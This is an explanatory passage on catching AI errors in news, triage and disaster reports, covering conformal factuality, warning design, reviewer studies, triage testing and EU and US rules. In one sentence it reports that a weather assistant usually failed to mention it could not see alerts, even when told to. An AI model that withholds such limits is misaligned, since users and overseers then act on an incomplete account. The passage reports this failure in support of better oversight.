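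The hallucination rate can even penalise a right answer. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its overall index and the absence of hallucination a weight of 5%. On 3,000 questions, Claude's results correspond to about 360 wrong answers among 630 responses that were not correct. If Claude replaced one "I don't know" with a right answer, the rate would be 360 out of 629, which is slightly higher. That rise would lower the model's index score by more than the extra right answer would raise it. The share of all questions answered wrongly would not change.

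Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). But its questions test recall, not whether a model can detect that it has misread a photograph or a patient's notes.

### Removing claims until an error rate is met

A situation report contains many claims, and an agency may want to keep the reliable ones. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), is a method for deciding which to remove. The agency first chooses the share of reports, α, that it will allow to contain an error. With α at 10%, the method works like this:

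1. People split a set of past AI reports into claims and mark each claim true or false.
2. A program gives every claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated drafts that agree with it.
3. For each past report, the program records the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or zero if there is none. Removing every claim up to that score would have left no errors.
4. The program sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of past reports. With 99 reports, this is the 90th.
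5. In each new report, the program removes every claim that scores at or below the chosen cut-off.

The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

It holds because a new report that resembles the old ones is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. In 90 of those positions, the cut-off is high enough to remove all the report's false claims.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.72. A claim about the river's peak that scores 0.97 stays in the flood report, and a claim about a collapsed bridge that scores 0.60 is removed. But if every draft contains the same misreading of the photograph, the false claim scores 1.0 and stays. Under the guarantee, false claims can remain in up to 10% of reports, which would be about one report a day for an agency that issues twelve a day.

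Mohri and Hashimoto could guarantee correctness of 80% to 90% on factual questions and mathematics problems while keeping most of the original output. A 99% guarantee would be much harder. With 99 past reports, the cut-off would be set by whichever report needed the highest one, so a single false claim with a very high score could cause the program to delete most of every future report. The guarantee also doesn't cover omissions, so even a blank page would satisfy it.

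The most serious weakness for news and disasters is the assumption that new reports resemble old ones. An agency might set its cut-off using reports from floods and then face an earthquake, where rumours spread differently and photographs show different damage. A false claim that would have scored 0.60 in a flood might score 0.95 in the earthquake because hundreds of people have repeated it. A newsroom that set its cut-off using routine council stories could have the same problem when it covers a shooting.

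Probability theory limits the loss. If d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any outcome, then

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α − d

With α at 10% and d at 20%, the guarantee falls from 90% to 70%. But nobody can measure d in the first hours of a disaster, when the agency most needs to know it. The 99 past reports may also be weaker evidence than they appear, since they come from five disasters and so cover only five sets of conditions. The agency could rely more on people at first and recalculate the cut-off as staff check claims from the new event.

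### Leaving out, marking or passing on

When a claim is uncertain, the system can remove it, mark it as unconfirmed, or pass the case to a person.

| Response | News | Medical triage | Disaster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | A quotation that nobody can trace to a recording or text | A diagnosis that the model inferred but no clinician made | A rumour about who started a fire |
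| Mark it as unconfirmed | An early death toll, with its source and time | "May take blood thinners; patient unsure" | A resident's report that a bridge has collapsed |
| Pass the case to a person | The name of a suspect | Chest pain in the transcript but not in the note | A photograph and a post that disagree about an ambulance's route |

Withholding an uncertain claim makes sense when readers don't need the detail. A news story about a water report still works without an expert's quotation, and an invented expert would do a lot of damage.

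Flagging an uncertain claim is better than withholding it when the reader can act on a possibility. "A resident reported at 6:10 a.m. that the campsite bridge has collapsed; no crew has checked" gives the manager a reason to send a drone. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not, because it applies equally to every sentence. Instructing a model to flag uncertainty may not be enough, since the weather assistant usually failed to mention that it couldn't see any alerts, even when told to.

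Passing the case to a person takes the most time, and it helps only if that person can find out more. A triage nurse can ask the patient about chest pain immediately. An editor at midnight may not be able to reach anyone who knows a suspect's name, and may have to leave it out anyway.

A system can sometimes avoid having to withhold or flag an uncertain claim by making a less specific one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Sometime in autumn" instead of a guessed date. "At least 12 people are stranded" may likewise be safe to report when an exact number isn't.

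### When silence is also an error

The scoring rule gives zero points for "I don't know", which makes sense for a quiz but not for an evacuation. Let L be the loss for a false statement and c the cost of saying nothing. Stating the claim is then better than silence when

p > (L − c) / (L + 1)

If L is 9 and silence costs nothing, the threshold is 90%. If silence costs 2 points, it falls to 70%.

Even this lower threshold is far above the probability at which people should act. In the flood, a 2% chance that someone needed rescue was enough to justify sending a boat. A system that removed every claim below 70% confidence would delete a report, 30% likely to be true, that a family was stranded, before the manager could weigh it. Claims about danger therefore need two thresholds, a high one above which the system states them as fact and a much lower one below which it leaves them out. Anything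 in between should reach the reader marked as unconfirmed.

The drawback of flagging is that it can produce a lot of warnings. Suppose each 40-claim report contains 0.4 errors on average, and a program flags eight claims per report and catches 80% of the errors. Readers would have to check an average of 25 flagged claims to find one error, and most would probably stop long before that.

In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts may have been irrelevant and reasonable to override, but the habit of overriding alerts makes it easier to dismiss one that matters.

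An agency could instead flag only the claims that decisions depend on. In the earlier example of four such claims, each with a 5.5% chance of being wrong, flagging all four would mean about 18 checks per error. That is only slightly better than 25, but every error found could change what the manager does.

### Whether warnings make readers more accurate

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more might be more useful to journalists than one that always answers. This is plausible if the model hedges on the doubtful claims. An editor could not use the hedges to decide which claims to check if the model hedged everything.

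Expressing doubt in AI answers can improve people's decisions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and co-authors had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

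Steyvers and colleagues found that matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make people's own answers more accurate. The two results are compatible, because a warning can stop someone from accepting a wrong answer without giving them the right one.

Highlighting shows readers which part of a text to doubt. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues asked people to research and compare products. Those who used an AI search tool relied too much on its answers when those answers were wrong. In a second experiment, participants who saw colour-coded highlighting of information that might be incorrect spotted substantially more of the errors and made more accurate decisions. The benefit might be smaller in an emergency, because directing a rescue is more stressful than shopping.

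The choice of words to highlight also matters. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. Highlighting the code that the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. The programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights marked code that a separate model predicted a programmer would change. A correct but unusual surname can have a low probability, so a newsroom tool that highlighted improbable words could lead editors to check words that are already right.

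Flagging some claims can also make the others look more reliable than they are. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated headlines without one as more accurate than they did when there were no warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also labelled some true headlines as verified, because readers could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check. A situation report could likewise label claims as confirmed, unconfirmed or not yet checked.

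## Human review, testing and legal duties

A situation report can label a claim as confirmed only if someone has checked it. A reviewer needs the original photograph to catch a false claim that a bridge has collapsed, because a caption written by the same model could contain the same mistake. The reviewer also needs time to look at the photograph and the authority to hold the report while the emergency manager waits.

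Reviewers also benefit from looking at the evidence before they read the draft. A reviewer who has just read "the bridge has collapsed" may see damage in a shadow, much as some radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms. One who looks first and notes "deck intact, water just below" can compare the draft with an independent judgment. This takes about as long as working without AI, so an agency would have to reserve it for details that could change a decision, such as the state of a bridge or a patient's urgency level.

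### Comparing three aids for reviewers

Software can make checking faster by showing the reviewer less to read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, tested whether people still catch errors when they have less to read. They had 162 people in the US judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers had a language model write plausible wrong answers, then edited them to match the style of the true ones.

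One group of 54 people could open the whole article. A second group saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Aid | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted as right | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
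| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The times cover only correct judgments.

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw explanations accepted about 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy hides how often reviewers accept wrong answers, and would hide it more in normal use, where errors are rarer. If 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate. Reviewers may not notice their mistakes either, since all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments.

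People who used the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for those who had the whole article. In a newsroom, that would mean more time spent confirming facts that were already correct. For lists and summaries, the whole article led to more accurate judgments than the explanations did. It also led to slightly more accurate judgments than the paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

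The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually prompted the model to justify the answer, although its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. A model prompted to look for evidence for and against each answer might mislead people less. The participants were also members of the public with little at stake, and the researchers excluded work by people who had hardly opened the aid. Busy reviewers who skip the evidence could do worse than any of the three groups.

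If these catch rates applied to 40-claim reports with 1% of claims wrong, about 10% of reports would still contain an error after reviewers checked them against the whole document. The figure would be 7% if reviewers saw paragraphs and 21% if they saw explanations. A sensible default would be to show reviewers the relevant passage with a link to the full document, and to hide any explanation until they have decided.

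### How much a team can check

Suppose an agency produces 200 reports a day with 40 claims each, and a reviewer needs 15 seconds per claim. Checking everything would take

200 × 40 × 15 seconds = 120,000 seconds ≈ 33 hours

Even 15 seconds is optimistic, because at the speeds in the CSIRO experiment the same work would take about 73 hours with paragraphs and 102 hours with whole documents.

Reports also arrive unevenly. At 15 seconds per claim, each report takes ten minutes to review, so two reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up with the average of about eight reports an hour. But if 25 reports arrived at once during a flood, the last would wait about two hours for approval, and road conditions might have changed by then.

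Review therefore has to be selective. If the agency checked only the four claims per report that decisions depend on, it would have 800 claims, which would take about ten hours to check against whole documents. In the earlier example, each of those four claims had a 5.5% chance of being wrong, and each of the others had a 0.5% chance. The 800 claims, a tenth of the total, would contain about 44 of the day's 80 errors. Reviewers who caught 74% of those 44 errors would still miss about 12.

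A program that selects claims for review may also fail to recognise important ones. Checking a small random sample of the remaining claims would give an estimate of how many errors the selection misses. Someone also has to read the evidence for anything the text left out, and none of these times include that work.

### Procedures in newsrooms, clinics and emergency agencies

At Cleveland.com, an editor and the reporter who gathered the notes both check each AI draft, whereas Berlingske's rules depended on the person using the tool.

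Guidance from the European Commission (2026) describes a stronger control, in which the responsible editor must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including its facts and the reliability of its sources. The guidance also treats any substantive AI change after approval as new, unreviewed text. This rule is useful for newsrooms that let a program shorten or translate stories after an editor has approved them.

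In a clinic, the obvious person to review an AI note is the clinician who was in the room, and the best time is before the patient leaves. A doctor who signs the note two hours later is checking it against memory, and could easily approve a blood sugar of 7.0% when the patient said 7.7%. The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples describe a similar arrangement for benefit applications, in which an AI system transcribes and summarises a conversation and the official who took part checks the summary before using it.

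Emergency call centres can also keep the original evidence in front of the reviewer. Another of the Commission's examples is a tool that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency while a person talks to the caller. If the tool flags chest pain, the call-taker can ask the caller about it.

Network Rail's procedure for the bridge photograph goes further, because sending staff to inspect the bridge produces new evidence. The procedure is the same whether the false detail came from a hoaxer, a resident or a model.

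### Testing with real users

An organisation should test the whole process before release, including the people who will use it. Tests of the model alone can mislead, because measured triage errors depend on the form of the answer and simulated patients behave differently from real ones. Testers also need to count wrong decisions separately from harmless mistakes. Professional judgment helps with this, which is why the broadcasters in the EBU study had journalists rate the answers.

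Use of triage tools has grown much faster than the evidence about them. Alamoudi and colleagues report that a national service in Rwanda handled nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. In England, patients sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, about three times as many as two years earlier, and the systems receiving them increasingly use AI to route patients. Yet the review by Alamoudi and colleagues found only four safety studies with real primary care patients, and none involved generative AI.

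The four studies show several ways to run such a test, and how little a small one can prove:

- In Finland, researchers compared a tool's advice with a nurse's assessment of 877 walk-in patients. They rated 97.6% of the advice safe, although it matched the nurse's exact category only 53.7% of the time.
- A Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies among the patients who tried it. With only ten cases, it could still miss as many as 26% of emergencies.
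- A Dutch app had 4,456 survey respondents, but researchers compared its advice with a nurse's for only 126 of them.
- A US study checked whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of the 16 who did, the tool had failed to send two. More than half of the people it had classed as emergencies never went.

The review combined the three studies with comparable results and estimated that triage was safe 90.8% of the time, but the 95% confidence interval, from 31.9% to 99.5%, is too wide to show how safe the tools are. None of the studies examined whether accuracy differed by age, sex, ethnicity or income, so a tool with good average accuracy could still perform badly for one group.

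A convincing test has to be larger. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 2% of emergencies, it would have to handle about 150 emergencies without missing any. If 5% of users have an emergency, that means recruiting about 3,000 people. The test could run alongside normal care, with nurses deciding without seeing the tool's advice. This would protect the patients and provide an independent judgment of each case, but a second stage would have to measure how nurses behave once they can see the advice.

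A hospital could test its reviewers by inserting 25 known mistakes into practice notes, such as a missing "no" or another patient's allergy, and counting how many the staff catch. If they catch ten, the hospital should not assume that review removes most errors. Practice notes are safer than live ones because a planted error in a live note could reach a patient.

### Monitoring, correction and incident reports

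Testing needs to continue after release because the evidence, the users and the model all change. A company may replace the model behind a tool without changing the tool's name.

Small samples won't show whether an update has increased the error rate. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a sample of 300 claims would contain about three errors before the update and six after it, a difference that could easily be chance. An agency would need to check about 2,300 claims before the update and 2,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 45.8 seconds per claim, each set would take about 29 hours. Rerunning a fixed set of difficult cases after each update would be much quicker, but it would find only the kinds of error that someone had thought to include.

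When someone finds an error, the organisation has to correct every copy and find out whether anyone acted on it. It should also keep the evidence, the AI draft, the reviewer's changes and the final text so that it can trace where the error entered. An error caused by a faulty transcript needs a different fix from one missed because the reviewer had no time to open the recording.

Incident reports should include near misses. An editor who finds an expert the tool invented before the story is published learns as much about the tool as one who finds the error afterwards, without anyone being harmed. But staff are unlikely to report near misses if they expect to be blamed.

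### The EU's rules for triage and dispatch

The EU's AI Act lists systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or triage emergency patients as high-risk. The European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that this does not ban them. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires developers of these systems to manage risks, keep logs and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. People overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum time for review.

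These duties don't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including disclosure of AI-generated public-interest text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including emergency triage and dispatch |
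| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

Many of the tools that write text for emergency services may escape the high-risk rules altogether. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not final, but its published examples show how it currently draws the line:

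- A system that classifies emergency calls by urgency is high-risk.
- A system that only transcribes the calls and picks out keywords is not.
- A system that tells a commander where casualties are and what their body temperature is falls within the listed uses but qualifies for an exemption.

The Commission's reason for the exemption is that such a system merely provides "existing and factual information in a structured manner". That reason depends on the system being accurate. If it gets a casualty's temperature wrong, the person setting priorities could make the wrong decision, even though the law treats the tool as low-risk. The flood report could qualify for the same exemption if it only organised information and left the priorities to the manager.

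### The EU's disclosure rule for public text

The disclosure rule covers AI-generated or AI-altered text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that it has applied since 2 August 2026. An AI summary on a newspaper's website and an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media both need a label.

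The publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system isn't enough, and neither is having an editorial policy. Berlingske had a policy, but that alone wouldn't have exempted its water article if the rule had applied in May 2026. A civil protection agency can publish an AI-written safety warning without a label if an official approves it and the agency takes responsibility for it.

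The rule doesn't cover several of the texts that cause problems. It doesn't apply to a chatbot's news summary that only the user sees or a situation report that stays within an agency, because neither is published. Police can also publish an AI-written warning about a terrorist threat without a label or human review if the law authorises this use.

The exception gives publishers a reason to check facts, since many presumably prefer not to label their work as AI-generated. But a publisher that skips the check can comply by adding the label, even if the text contains an invented quotation.

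### US rules on clinical software and health chatbots

In the United States, the main question is whether software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them.

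This condition nearly requires access to the original evidence, but it concerns whether the software lets a doctor check a recommendation, not whether a busy doctor has time to. The CSIRO experiment suggests that a recommendation with a link to the patient's blood results is much easier to check than one with a fluent explanation.

The exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. Whether a consumer health chatbot is a device depends largely on its intended use, so the device rules may cover a chatbot that diagnoses a disease but not one that offers general information. This distinction is hard to apply to a product that answers both "what is asthma?" and "should I go to hospital tonight?"

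The FDA has no finished policy for generative AI devices. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Both criteria are needed because even a device that takes no action by itself can contribute to harm. For example, a doctor could withhold a blood thinner because an AI summary of a transfer call wrongly lists it as given.

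Patients, health providers and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments, and it still planned to develop its policy in November, as reported by Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Should developers have to prove more before release?

The case for stricter testing is strongest for tools that decide who gets help first. Their failures are hard to see after release, because patients may never contact the company again after its chatbot tells them to stay home. The three chatbots that doctors rated in July 2026 still underestimated the urgency of 8% to 22% of emergencies. Millions of people can use a new chatbot before anyone publishes a study of it.

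The main counterargument is that delay can also harm patients. The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, warns that poorly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment, though it accepts that rules can also be too weak. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only provided more time. Models also change so quickly that one tested in a year-long trial could be out of use by the time the trial ends.

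Which side is right depends partly on how quickly monitoring would reveal a bad tool. Suppose a health service sees 1,000 patients a day and undertriages 20 of them. A new tool has an 80% chance of reducing that to 15 and a 20% chance of increasing it to 60. Delaying its release for a 100-day test would mean missing the chance to prevent an expected 0.8 × 5 × 100 = 400 cases of undertriage. Releasing it immediately would add an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8 cases for each day that the harm went unnoticed. If the test reliably identified a bad tool, it would be worthwhile whenever monitoring would take more than 50 days to identify one.

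These numbers are invented, but 50 days doesn't seem long, because undertriage often goes unrecorded. An editor can immediately see mistakes in headlines suggested by a newsroom tool, so a long trial of that tool would make little sense.

### Duties that reduce errors and duties that assign blame

| Duty | What it does about a wrong detail |
|---|---|
| Check the facts before publication | Can catch it, if the reviewer opens the evidence |
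| Test the system before release | Can make it less common |
| Give a reviewer the power to stop the output | Can keep anyone from acting on it |
| Report serious incidents | Can prevent a repeat, but only after harm |
| Label the text as AI-generated | Leaves it in the text; may make some readers more careful |
| Name the person or company responsible | Leaves it in the text; tells readers whom to ask for a correction |
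| Make someone pay for the harm | Works only through the incentive to prevent it |

Blame can still improve safety if it falls on someone who can prevent the error. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that US provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is persuasive for errors in the model, because a doctor can't inspect the model's training or run it on thousands of test cases.

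But a developer can't control how long a hospital gives the doctor to check a note, or whether the recording is still available. It would make more sense to hold the developer responsible for the tool's tested error rate and the hospital for the conditions of review. Irons and colleagues note that some legal, research and healthcare organisations instead make the individual user responsible for the accuracy of AI answers. If that user has only an AI explanation to rely on, as the third group in their experiment did, the policy assigns blame for errors but does little to help the user catch them.
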